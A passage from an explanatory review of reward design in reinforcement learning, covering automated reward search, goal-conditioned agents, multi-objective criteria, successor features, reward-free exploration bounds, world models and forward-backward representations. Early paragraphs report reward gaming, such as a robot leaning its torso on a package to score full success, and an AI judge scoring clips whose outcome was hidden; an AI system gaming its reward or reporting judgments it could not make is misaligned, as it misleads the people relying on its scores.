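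On Meta-World, the distance from the reference reward was about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, it fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not reliably produce better policies. The search found rewards that trained better policies without getting closer to the reference.

This works well when F is sound, as it seems to be for pressing a button. But if F gives flailing high scores, a better search will find a reward that produces flailing that scores even higher. The BIRD team expects stronger methods to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They have not tested this prediction.

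One remedy is to have a vision-language model check the robot's behavior. On the package task, Lee and colleagues' system reached a 100% success rate early in the search, but the robot was leaning its torso against the package instead of using its hands. The vision-language model detected this, and the system rewrote the reward so that the robot was rewarded for moving the package only when both hands were touching it. The alignment score, which measures how well the robot follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. But another vision-language model gave these scores, so they do not show that people would agree with them.

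Sadikoglu and colleagues also used a model to monitor the robot, but they asked human raters too. The raters preferred the new system's behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51 to 63% of comparisons, which is a modest advantage at best.

The BIRD team found that Claude Opus 5's ratings were furthest from the benchmark on high-scoring policies, where the average gap was about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A judge like this would have most trouble telling good policies from very good ones, though some disagreement with a flawed benchmark may be justified. Some camera angles also hid the outcome the model was supposed to judge. The model scored those clips anyway, and only human inspection revealed the problem. Recordings of human movement can supply some of what the reward leaves out, but they do not show how hard a robot may press on a patient's arm.

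Automating reward design also doesn't remove the need to train a separate agent for every reward. On HumanoidBench, searching for a reward for a single task took about 24 hours of computing on an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip.

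## Choosing the goal or the weights after training

The simplest ways to avoid training a separate agent for every reward are to let the user choose a goal, or the weights on a list of objectives, after training.

### Giving the agent a goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input along with the current state, so the same agent can go to the door or the window, depending on which the user names. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained value functions with the same two inputs. Their function V(s, g) estimates the long-term reward from state s when the goal is g. They split the observed values into one list of numbers for each state and another for each goal, then trained the system to predict both lists. They showed that the trained function also worked for goals that had not come up in training.

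Such an agent is hard to train if it earns a reward only at the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Every action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 per step until the row matches a randomly chosen target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent will almost never reach the target and see a reward other than −1.

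The remedy is to learn from the failures. Suppose the agent was aiming for 1111 and ended at 0110. It can still learn from the run how to reach 0110. The algorithm stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with 0110 as the goal, so the relabelled copy of the run counts as a success. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. DQN, a standard algorithm, could solve the task with up to 13 bits on its own and with up to 50 when it also learned from the relabelled runs.

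Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object. The goal was a position, and the reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to it. The agents did better with this yes-or-no reward than with shaped rewards, and the policies worked on a physical robot without further training. For comparison, Andrychowicz and colleagues cite earlier work on stacking one brick on another that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms.

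However, the user can ask only for things that count as goals. In the robot experiments, a goal was a position in space, so nobody could have asked for the box to end up on its side. More fundamentally, naming a goal can't express a dense reward. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned the fastest route to every shelf, and its owner now wants to penalize it by 1 for each step on a wet patch of floor. If the fastest route to a shelf crosses the patch, the owner can't name any shelf that means "go there, but keep off the wet floor". The owner could name a series of stops that lead around the patch, but would then be planning the route by hand.

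### Several objectives at once

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe goal-conditioned learning as a restricted kind of multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the user may pick exactly one objective and ignore the rest. The general version lets the user trade objectives off against each other. At each step the environment gives the agent a list of rewards, one per objective, and the value of a policy is a list too:

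**V**^π = expected value of (**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …)

A utility function u turns this list into a single number that reflects what the user wants. If the designer knows u before training, the agent can learn one policy for it. If not, the agent can learn a set of policies, and the user can pick one later.

Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice of adding all the objectives into one reward and adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable. The driving researchers in Knox and colleagues' survey worked this way. Designers who do this see only the few trade-offs they happen to try. They also have to guess what each weight will do, since doubling the weight on a power station's output, for example, need not double the output. And they end up making decisions that belong to others, such as how a government should balance irrigation against flood risk.

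Separate objectives also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If it uses one combined value, it might report that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451, which explains very little. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or gave too much weight to a small risk.

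Hayes and colleagues cite work on training a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly while losing little torque. The first study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. A second study compared policies from several utility functions and found some better than those in the first.

### Which policies to keep

The agent can't keep every policy, so it needs a rule for discarding those that no user would want. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the user always prefers more of each objective, some policy on the front will be the best choice.

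The front can be very large. If the user's utility is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1, the user needs only a smaller set, called a convex coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights.

A reservoir that supplies two villages illustrates the difference. One policy sends all the water to the first village, which receives 10 units a year. Another does the reverse. A third supplies both, but loses water in the canals and delivers only 4 units to each. Every year, the three policies' returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

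All three policies are on the Pareto front, since none dominates another, but (4, 4) is never the best under a weighted sum. If the first village has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4, and at least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more. The convex coverage set therefore contains only the two policies that give one village no water. If the shared policy delivered 6 units to each village, it would be the best choice for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

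Suppose the villages agree to judge each year by how much water the worse-off village receives. The utility function is then u = min(V₁, V₂), and (4, 4) is the best of the three. But they could toss a coin each year to decide which village gets all the water. Whether this is better depends on when they apply the utility function.

| Policy | Expected return | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
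|---|---|---|---|
| All to the first village | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| All to the second village | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Share | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin each year | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The third column takes the average first and then applies u. Hayes and colleagues call this criterion "scalarised expected returns", or SER:

u(expected value of (**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + …))

The fourth column applies u to each year and then averages, which they call "expected scalarised returns", or ESR:

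expected value of u(**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + …)

Under SER, the coin toss ranks highest because each village receives an average of 5 units a year. Under ESR, it is worthless because one village goes without water every year. SER might suit villages with large storage tanks, and ESR might suit villages whose crops die in a single dry season. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer may care about average punctuality or may fine every late arrival. The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, so a designer who uses only weighted sums never has to choose between them.

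The coin toss also affects which policies are worth keeping. Its expected return of (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), so once the agent may choose at random, the shared policy drops off the Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues cite a general result that random mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough for any utility function that increases with every objective. But this holds only if users care about the expected return. Under ESR, an agent that kept only the two extreme policies would have discarded the shared policy, which the villages need. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR.

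ESR also complicates training, because the best action can depend on the rewards received so far. Suppose that halfway through the year one village has received 4 units and the other none. The next release should go to the village with none, but the water level and the season are the same whichever village that is. Standard algorithms choose actions from the current state alone, so they can miss the best action. One solution is to include the totals so far in the state.

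### New weights without new training

Weighted sums can't express what the villages want, but they make it very cheap to evaluate a policy under a new reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ·w

In the Q-function of a policy π, the weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

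Q^π(s, a) = expected value of (φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …)
= expected value of (φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …)·w
= ψ^π(s, a)·w

The small numbers on φ count steps. The list ψ contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. They don't depend on w, so an agent that has learned ψ for a policy can compute each of that policy's Q-values for any new weights with one multiplication per feature. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the list of expected discounted visit counts.

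In the corridor, the features are "reached the near prize", "reached the far prize" and "took a step". At γ = 0.9, the successor features from the starting cell are (0.81, 0, 1.9) for the policy that always goes left and (0, 0.349, 6.51) for the one that always goes right. The table shows each policy's value under three sets of weights.

| Near prize | Far prize | Each step | Always left | Always right |
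|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 4.05 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 4.05 | 6.97 |
| 5 | 20 | −1 | 2.15 | 0.46 |

Doubling the value of the far prize makes the robot prefer it, and adding a penalty of 1 per step makes the robot prefer the near prize again. Neither change requires more training.

The agent can learn ψ with the same methods it uses for Q-values, treating each feature as a reward. If the user supplies examples of rewards instead of weights, finding w is an ordinary regression problem. The formula can represent any reward the designer knows before training, because the designer can make that reward a feature. It can represent a reward chosen later only if that reward is a weighted sum of the existing features.

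### Combining old policies

Successor features show how good each old policy is under the new weights, but all of them may be mediocre. Barreto and colleagues therefore combine them through "generalised policy improvement", or GPI. In each state, the agent looks up the Q-value of every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)

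They prove that if the estimated Q-values are off by at most ε, the new policy satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

in every state and for every action. With exact estimates, the combined policy is at least as good everywhere as the best of the old ones, and it can be better than all of them. Take the corridor with prizes of 5 and 10. From the starting cell, going left is better. One cell further right, going left is worth 5 × 0.9³ = 3.65 and going right 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87, so the robot should go right. GPI switches direction between these two cells, while each old policy goes the wrong way in part of the corridor.

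Barreto and colleagues also limit how far GPI can fall short of the best possible policy. If the agent has learned the best policies for weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss under new weights w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × the distance from w to the nearest wⱼ + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list at any step. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved. The guarantee is loose, though. Suppose γ is 0.99, φ_max and the length of w are both 1, and the nearest known weights are 0.1 away. Even with perfect estimates, the loss could be as much as 20, when no policy could earn more than 100 in total.

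In the first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up objects on the way to a goal. The objects belonged to three classes, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in total. Agents with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies in a simpler way. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

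In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four of 12 targets, and its performance on the other eight also improved. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had accounted for the eight test tasks before training began, which makes the improvement less surprising.

GPI can fail even if the successor features are exact. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller in a new city who knows the best place for coffee and the best place for food. Other places serve both, but finding them takes a little research. In this example, the agent has learned one policy for wanting only coffee and one for wanting only food. A traveller who wants both equally would get a reward of about 0.71 from either specialist, and 1 minus the penalty for research from a place that does both equally well. An agent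 using GPI never does the research, because both old policies would go to the usual specialist afterwards, and the research would only reduce the reward.

The same problem would affect a self-driving car. If the crash penalty rose from 10 to 180,000 after training, successor features could immediately show that every old policy was too dangerous. But if all those policies were trained with the low penalty, GPI might have no careful driving to reuse.

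### One network for all the weights

A larger library of policies would help, but the number of policies needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of tank purchases that had 17 objectives. Trying three values for each weight would give about 129 million combinations.

Borsa and colleagues instead train a single network that covers many policies. It takes a list of numbers z as an extra input, where z is the set of weights for which a policy is best. The output ψ(s, a, z) gives the successor features of that policy, and the Q-value of policy z on task w is

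Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

These are "universal successor features". A user can set z to the new weights w and follow the resulting policy. This special case is a universal value function like those Schaul and colleagues trained, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also points out. The user can instead apply GPI to any collection of z values, such as the weights from training. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) likewise defines the GPI policy as a function of both the state and the weights.

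Setting z = w removes the distance between the new task and the nearest old one, but the network may estimate ψ badly for weights it has never seen. Setting z to the training weights instead makes the estimates more reliable, but the policies for those weights may not include the best one for the new task.

Borsa and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room with TVs, balls, hats and balloons. Each of the four features represented collecting one kind of object, and each of the four training tasks rewarded a single kind. They then stopped all learning and gave the agents new weights, including negative ones for objects to avoid, although the agents had never experienced a negative reward. All the agents did fairly well, but those with universal successor features did considerably better than those with ordinary universal value functions.

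GPI over the four training policies worked better than setting z = w. Adding the new task's own policy to the four sometimes made the results worse, especially with negative weights, probably because the network's estimates for that policy were poor. Training the network on a wider range of z values made setting z = w almost as good as GPI, though this comparison used only three runs.

In a more recent test, Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors exactly in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. They compared several methods, including GPI and universal successor features, which had similar total errors and differed mainly in where the errors came from.

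### Features that can express the task

All of these methods need features that can express the later task. Touati and colleagues give an example in which two well-chosen features do the work of many. Imagine n states in a ring, numbered from 0 to n − 1, where the agent can move one place in either direction. The obvious way to let a user pick any state as the goal is to have one feature per state, or n features in all. But the following two are enough:

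φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

These are the coordinates of the states if they are spread evenly around a circle. To send the agent to state g, the user sets the weights to w = (cos(2πg/n), sin(2πg/n)). The reward in state s is then

φ(s)·w = cos(2π(s − g)/n)

which is 1 at the goal and falls steadily to its lowest value on the opposite side of the ring. The best policy is to take the shorter way round to g. The user doesn't have to work out these weights. If the task is "1 at g and 0 elsewhere", regression on the two features gives the same weights multiplied by a positive constant, which does not change the best policy. On a grid with d dimensions and n positions in each, 2d features are enough to reach all nᵈ states. For three dimensions and 100 positions, that means six features for a million goals.

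If the designer had used the state's number, s, as the only feature, the reward would be s multiplied by a weight. Its highest value would be at state n − 1 if the weight was positive and at state 0 if it was negative, so the user could send the agent to only those two states. Using the coordinates x and y as features in a maze causes the same problem. Any reward of the form ax + by increases in one direction, so it can't have its peak at a chosen point in the middle.

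In an experiment by Touati and colleagues with 20 goals in a maze, several standard methods for learning features failed to produce good policies. The researchers believe this happened because x and y already describe the agent's position completely, leaving the methods nothing useful to learn. Features can therefore contain all the information about a state and still be useless for choosing goals by setting weights. Adding x² + y² as a third feature would allow a reward that peaks at any chosen point, but the designer would have to think of it before training.

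If a later reward is only roughly a weighted sum of the features, the agent can use the weighted sum closest to it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantee is still possible. Di Ventura and colleagues' version of the guarantee adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the true reward and the approximation. A small gap therefore does little harm, but the gap can be large if the features leave out an objective.

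### Objectives missing from the list

The most serious objection to choosing weights afterwards is that the list of objectives has to be complete before training. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with total pollution as one of its objectives. After training, someone sees on a map that pollution is high around a school. The designers now need two pollution objectives, one for the whole area and one for places such as schools and hospitals.

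No choice of weights can fix this, because the agent has learned how much pollution each policy causes in total but not how much of it reaches the school. A higher weight on pollution might even increase pollution at the school, if the policy with the lowest total sends more cars past it. Hayes and colleagues treat the discovery as a reason to revise the problem itself, which can change the whole set of policies worth learning. Changing weights would have made it just as hard to correct the boat in CoastRunners if the features had included "targets hit" but not "progress along the course".

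A long list reduces this risk but makes the choice harder for the user. People can look at what each policy achieves and pick one when there are two or three objectives, but they need help when there are many. Hayes and colleagues describe a system in which the user compares pairs of outcomes, and the answers are used to build a model of their utility function. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they weigh several rewards against each other after training.

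The agent can also learn its features from data, as in forward-backward representations, so designers don't have to write a list of objectives. The data then have to include the places and actions that later tasks will involve.

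## Exploring without a reward: what it costs in data

An agent that will get its reward later has to gather data without knowing which states and actions will matter. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data would prepare it for any reward. They had in mind designers who revise the reward by trial and error, a practice Knox and colleagues later found in driving research. Collecting new data for every version of the reward is wasteful.

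### Explore first, plan later

In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes of H steps each, recording states and actions but seeing no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. Someone gives it a reward function, with values between 0 and 1 at each step, and it must use its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The person choosing the reward function may look at the data first and may pick the one that is hardest for the agent. K measures how much data the agent uses.

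Wandering at random is a poor way to explore, because it can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner. Jin and colleagues' algorithm instead makes up a temporary reward for each state s and step h, worth 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on this reward and produces policies that reach s at that step about as often as any policy can. The agent keeps the policies for all the states and steps. To build its dataset, it picks one of them at random for each episode and takes a random action at the target state, so that the records cover every action. It then estimates the transition probabilities by counting:

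estimate of p(s′ | s, a) = (times that action a in state s led to s′) / (times that the agent took a in s)

It does this separately for each step of the episode. When someone specifies a reward, a standard planning method finds the best policy for that reward under the estimated probabilities.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn what happens there. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, even the best policy reaches a certain state only once in a million episodes. The algorithm only has to cover states that some policy reaches with probability at least δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. There are at most S neglected states at each of H steps, and landing in one affects the total reward by at most H, so neglecting them all changes a policy's value by at most S × H × δ × H = ε/2.

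One dataset can be used for every reward because the reward doesn't affect the environment's transition probabilities. With enough data, a policy's value computed from the estimated probabilities is within ε of its true value, for every policy and every reward. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the best policy has a true value of 5. Its estimated value is then at least 4.9. The planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so that policy's estimated value is also at least 4.9, and its true value is at least 4.8.

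The reward in this setting can depend on the step as well as the state, so the user can multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, or set it to 0 after the eighth step. The owner of the corridor robot could therefore change the discount factor or shorten the horizon after exploration, but the states, the actions and the maximum horizon H stay fixed. The guarantee covers only the expected total reward, so it does not apply if the owner wants the policy with the best worst-case total.

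### How many episodes it takes

Jin and colleagues proved that about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes are enough, where A is the number of actions. This figure, like the others below, leaves out constants, logarithms and, unless stated, terms that matter less as ε shrinks. An older algorithm, R-max, would need at least S²AH¹¹/ε³ episodes for the same task.

Later algorithms waste less effort on individual states. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) computes an upper limit on the error in the agent's estimates for any policy and any reward, and sends the agent where this limit is highest. This reduces the data needed by a factor of H. The algorithm in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) reduces it by another factor of H. It gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar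 states that shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n visits, instead of the usual 1/√n.

No algorithm can improve on this by more than constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues showed that some environments require at least S²AH²/ε² episodes, even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The algorithms also allow these probabilities to change from step to step, which left a gap of a factor of H between the upper and lower bounds. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed the gap by proving a lower bound of S²AH³/ε². In the proof, the agent can wait before leaving its starting state, and the transition probabilities depend on when it leaves. A reward chosen later can make any one departure time the only good choice, so the agent has to learn the probabilities for all of them.

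Exploration takes fewer episodes if designers can list the candidate rewards in advance. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "reward-agnostic" exploration, whereas "reward-free" exploration has to work for any reward. The agent still explores without seeing a reward, but the number of candidates can be at most polynomial in S, A and H. About SAH³/ε² episodes are then enough if ε is small. According to Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that knows its one reward from the start needs just as many.

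The last column of the table compares the leading terms for 1,000 states and 20 steps.

| Result | Rewards covered | Episodes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | S²AH⁵/ε² is enough | 400,000 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | any | S²AH⁴/ε² is enough | 20,000 |
| Ménard and colleagues | any | S²AH³/ε² is enough | 1,000 |
| Ridel and Cohen | any | at least S²AH³/ε² | 1,000 |
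| Li and colleagues | a fixed list | SAH³/ε² is enough | 1 |

Leaving the reward entirely open therefore multiplies the data needed by S, the number of states. With 1,000 states, the agent needs about 1,000 times as many episodes as it would for one known reward, so a day of data collection becomes almost three years. In the worst case, reward-free exploration saves data only if designers would otherwise collect a fresh dataset for each of more than about 1,000 rewards.

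The saving in data from a fixed list is less certain, because researchers have proved it only for very accurate policies. The best bound for a list, from Ridel and Cohen, has a second term of S²AH⁴/ε, which is larger than the first unless the error ε is below 1/(SH). With 1,000 states and 20 steps, that threshold is 0.00005, in a total reward of up to 20. At an error of 0.05, the second term alone is as large as the amount of data needed when the reward is left wholly open. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a gap between the upper and lower bounds at low accuracy, so a better algorithm may exist.

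### Where the extra factor comes from

Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses a state where each action has a huge number of possible outcomes. For example, a machine might have two levers, each with the same 1,000 possible outcomes. On the first lever, half the outcomes have a probability of 0.11% and half have a probability of 0.09%, but the agent doesn't know which are which. On the second, every outcome has a probability of 0.1%.

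Suppose the agent knows that 500 particular outcomes will give a reward of 1, and that these are either all the likely ones or all the unlikely ones. It only has to find out whether the first lever gives that reward 55% or 45% of the time. After 400 pulls, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so either rate is two standard errors from 50%.

If someone names the 500 winning outcomes later, the agent has to learn which individual outcomes are likely. In 400,000 pulls, a likely outcome appears 440 times on average, compared with 400 if all outcomes were equally likely. The standard error is about 20, so the difference is again two standard errors. Judging each outcome with the same confidence therefore takes 1,000 times as many pulls.

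An agent with a known reward generally needs roughly one number for each action in each state, which measures how good that action is. An agent without a known reward needs the probability of every possible next state for each of those actions. There are S × A × S of these probabilities at each of H steps, which gives the factor S²AH. The remaining factor, H²/ε², comes from the accuracy required, since small errors add up over an episode.

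Counting the possible rewards leads to the same answer, because the data needed to cover several rewards at once grows with the logarithm of their number. If each of 1,000 states can have a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reward functions. The natural logarithm of that number is 693, which is close to S. The tank-purchase example has 129 million combinations of weights, and the logarithm of that number is only about 19. At high accuracy, an agent could therefore prepare for all those weights with far less data than it would need for every possible reward.

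But Li and colleagues assume that the rewards on the list do not depend on the data. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a designer who watches the agent and then thinks of a new term for the reward, as the driving researchers did. Jin and colleagues' guarantee does, but it requires more data.

All these results concern small, finite environments in which the agent can keep a separate count for every state. A picture of only 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states. Other results cover larger environments. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a bound of d³H⁶/ε² for a setting in which d known features describe the environment linearly, so the amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The bounds also describe the worst case. In the corridor, for example, each action leads to a single cell, so the agent has much less to learn than the lever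 example suggests.

The number of episodes doesn't measure the harm that exploration can do. The algorithm is designed to reach every state as often as possible, and without a reward it doesn't distinguish a crash from any other state. Li and colleagues mention research on reward-free exploration with safety constraints, but such constraints require designers to specify before training what the agent must avoid.

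### World models that plan once the goal is known

For larger environments, researchers replace the table of counts with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) trains such a model on records of states and actions without rewards, and uses it to plan. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, the agent usually carries out only the first action of its plan, then makes a new plan after the next observation.

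The system in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) turns camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how these lists change with each action. After training, the user supplies an image of the goal. The planner predicts the outcomes of 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and uses them to generate 300 new sequences. Each plan takes 30 such rounds, or predictions for 9,000 sequences of 25 actions each. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the system succeeded 87.5% of the time when the scene always looked the same.

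An image of a goal can't express a dense reward. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) uses a more flexible method and learns a scoring function from observations paired with their task scores. The planner then looks for action sequences with high predicted scores. The scoring function is separate from the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions, so in principle a user could replace one without retraining the other.

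Planning takes time at every decision. For the robot world model in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), one round takes about 1.2 to 1.7 seconds on a single graphics processor, depending on how far ahead it looks, with almost all of that time spent on prediction. An earlier model, Ctrl-World, takes 29 seconds for the predictions alone at the longest setting. Forward-backward representations avoid this delay because they produce a policy without planning.

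A world model also has to be accurate wherever the planner uses it. If its predictions are wrong, the planner may rank a bad action sequence above a good one, whatever the reward. A planner that looks 25 steps ahead will not account for a reward 30 steps away unless it estimates what happens after its plan ends.

### Practising skills without a reward

In skill discovery, the agent learns a collection of varied behaviours instead of a model. Its policy takes an extra input z, which selects a skill, and training makes the skills visit states that are as different as possible. A common objective is the mutual information between skills and states:

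I(s; z) = average over skills of D(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s))

Here ρ(s | z) is the share of discounted time that skill z spends in state s, and ρ(s) is the average of ρ(s | z) over all skills. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such skills prepare an agent for any later reward. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares, so for any reward, at least one corner is a best point. Every corner is also best for some reward. An agent with a policy for every corner would therefore have a best policy for any reward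 that depends only on the state.

Skills that maximise the mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward, but they usually cover only a few corners. With S states and A actions, there are at most S different skills, while the shape can have up to A^S corners. For 10 states and four actions, that means at most 10 skills and up to about a million corners.

The limit arises because all the skills have to be equally far from their average. In a plane, one can draw a circle through three points, but a fourth point will usually not lie on it. With three states, the shape lies in a plane, so there are normally at most three skills. There can be more if several corners are equally far from the average, or fewer, as in one example with three states and two skills. Giving the agent room for more skills only produces duplicates. A user who picks the best available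 skill for a new reward will therefore often get a policy that is not the best one for that reward.

The average of the skills is more useful as a starting point for further learning. For example, suppose an agent can spend practically all its time in any of three rooms. If it has one skill for each room and uses them equally often, its average is a third of its time in each. The divergence from this average to staying in any one room is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the agent instead starts out spending 80% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the divergence is only 0.22 for the first room but 2.30 for the other two. The even split therefore has the smallest worst-case divergence when any of the rooms could turn out to hold the reward.

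Eysenbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Once the reward is known, the agent moves from its starting distribution ρ to a new distribution ρ′ that minimises

(best possible reward − reward under ρ′) + D(ρ′ ‖ ρ)

The total is what the agent still loses after adapting plus a penalty for changing its behaviour. If an opponent picks the reward that makes this total as large as possible, the best starting point is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise the mutual information.

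This protects against the worst possible reward, which may be nothing like the rewards people choose. It also assumes an idealised agent that can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state. A real agent adjusts the parameters of its policy and has to explore to find out how this changes the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model "somewhat unrealistic" for this reason, and a designer cannot use the theorem to predict how many more episodes a real robot would need to learn its task.

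## One pretrained agent for any reward: forward-backward representations

Planning with a world model takes time at every decision, and a collection of skills usually lacks the best policy for a new reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a method that needs no planning and, in theory, gives an optimal policy for every reward. The agent learns two functions, F ("forward") and B ("backward"), from records of states and actions. When someone supplies a reward, a short calculation turns it into a list of numbers, the task vector z, which selects the policy. Unlike successor features, the method doesn't need a designer to choose features before training.

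### Counting future visits

The successor measure M of a policy π contains its visit counts, which don't depend on the reward, for every starting point:

M^π(s, a, s′) = expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following π

A visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit on the step after that as γ, then γ², and so on. Touati and colleagues count this way in their later test of the method, while Touati and Ollivier start one step earlier. In a continuous space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so M counts visits to regions instead of single states.

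To get a Q-value, the agent multiplies each count by the reward in that state and adds up the results:

Q^π(s, a) = sum over all states s′ of M^π(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

In matrix notation, this is Q = Mr. M depends on the environment and the policy, and r depends only on the task.

Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, each action picks the next state, and γ is 0.5. After its first action, the agent follows the policy "always go to state 1". If it goes to state 1 first, it stays there forever, so its discounted visits to state 1 add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and it never visits state 0. If it goes to state 0 first, it makes one visit there and then 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit to state 1. With a reward of 1 for entering state 1, the two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The table adds the opposite policy and a second reward function.

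| Policy | First action | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 0 | Q-value if state 1 pays 1 and state 0 pays 0 | Q-value if state 1 pays 1 and state 0 pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to state 1 | go to 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always go to state 1 | go to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always go to state 0 | go to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always go to state 0 | go to 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes the action with the highest value in its own Q-function. "Always go to state 1" is optimal when only state 1 gives a reward, because going to state 1 is worth 2 and going to state 0 is worth 1. It is no longer optimal if state 0 also gives a reward of 3, because going to state 0 is then worth 4 and going to state 1 is still worth 2.

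Storing M for every policy and searching for the best policy whenever the agent gets a new reward is impractical because there are too many policies. The four-room grid in which Di Ventura and colleagues compared methods has only 104 states and four actions, yet it allows about 4 × 10⁶² policies that always take the same action in the same state.

### Turning a reward into a policy

Touati and Ollivier avoid the search by labelling each policy with the task it is for. F, B and z are all lists of d numbers, and three formulas connect them:

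M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) × ρ(s′)

z = average of r(s)B(s) over the states in the training data

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz

M_z is the successor measure of the policy π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. FᵀB multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. F summarises where the agent will go from its current state and action, and B summarises how an agent can get to s′. If FᵀB is large, the agent is likely to spend time in s′.

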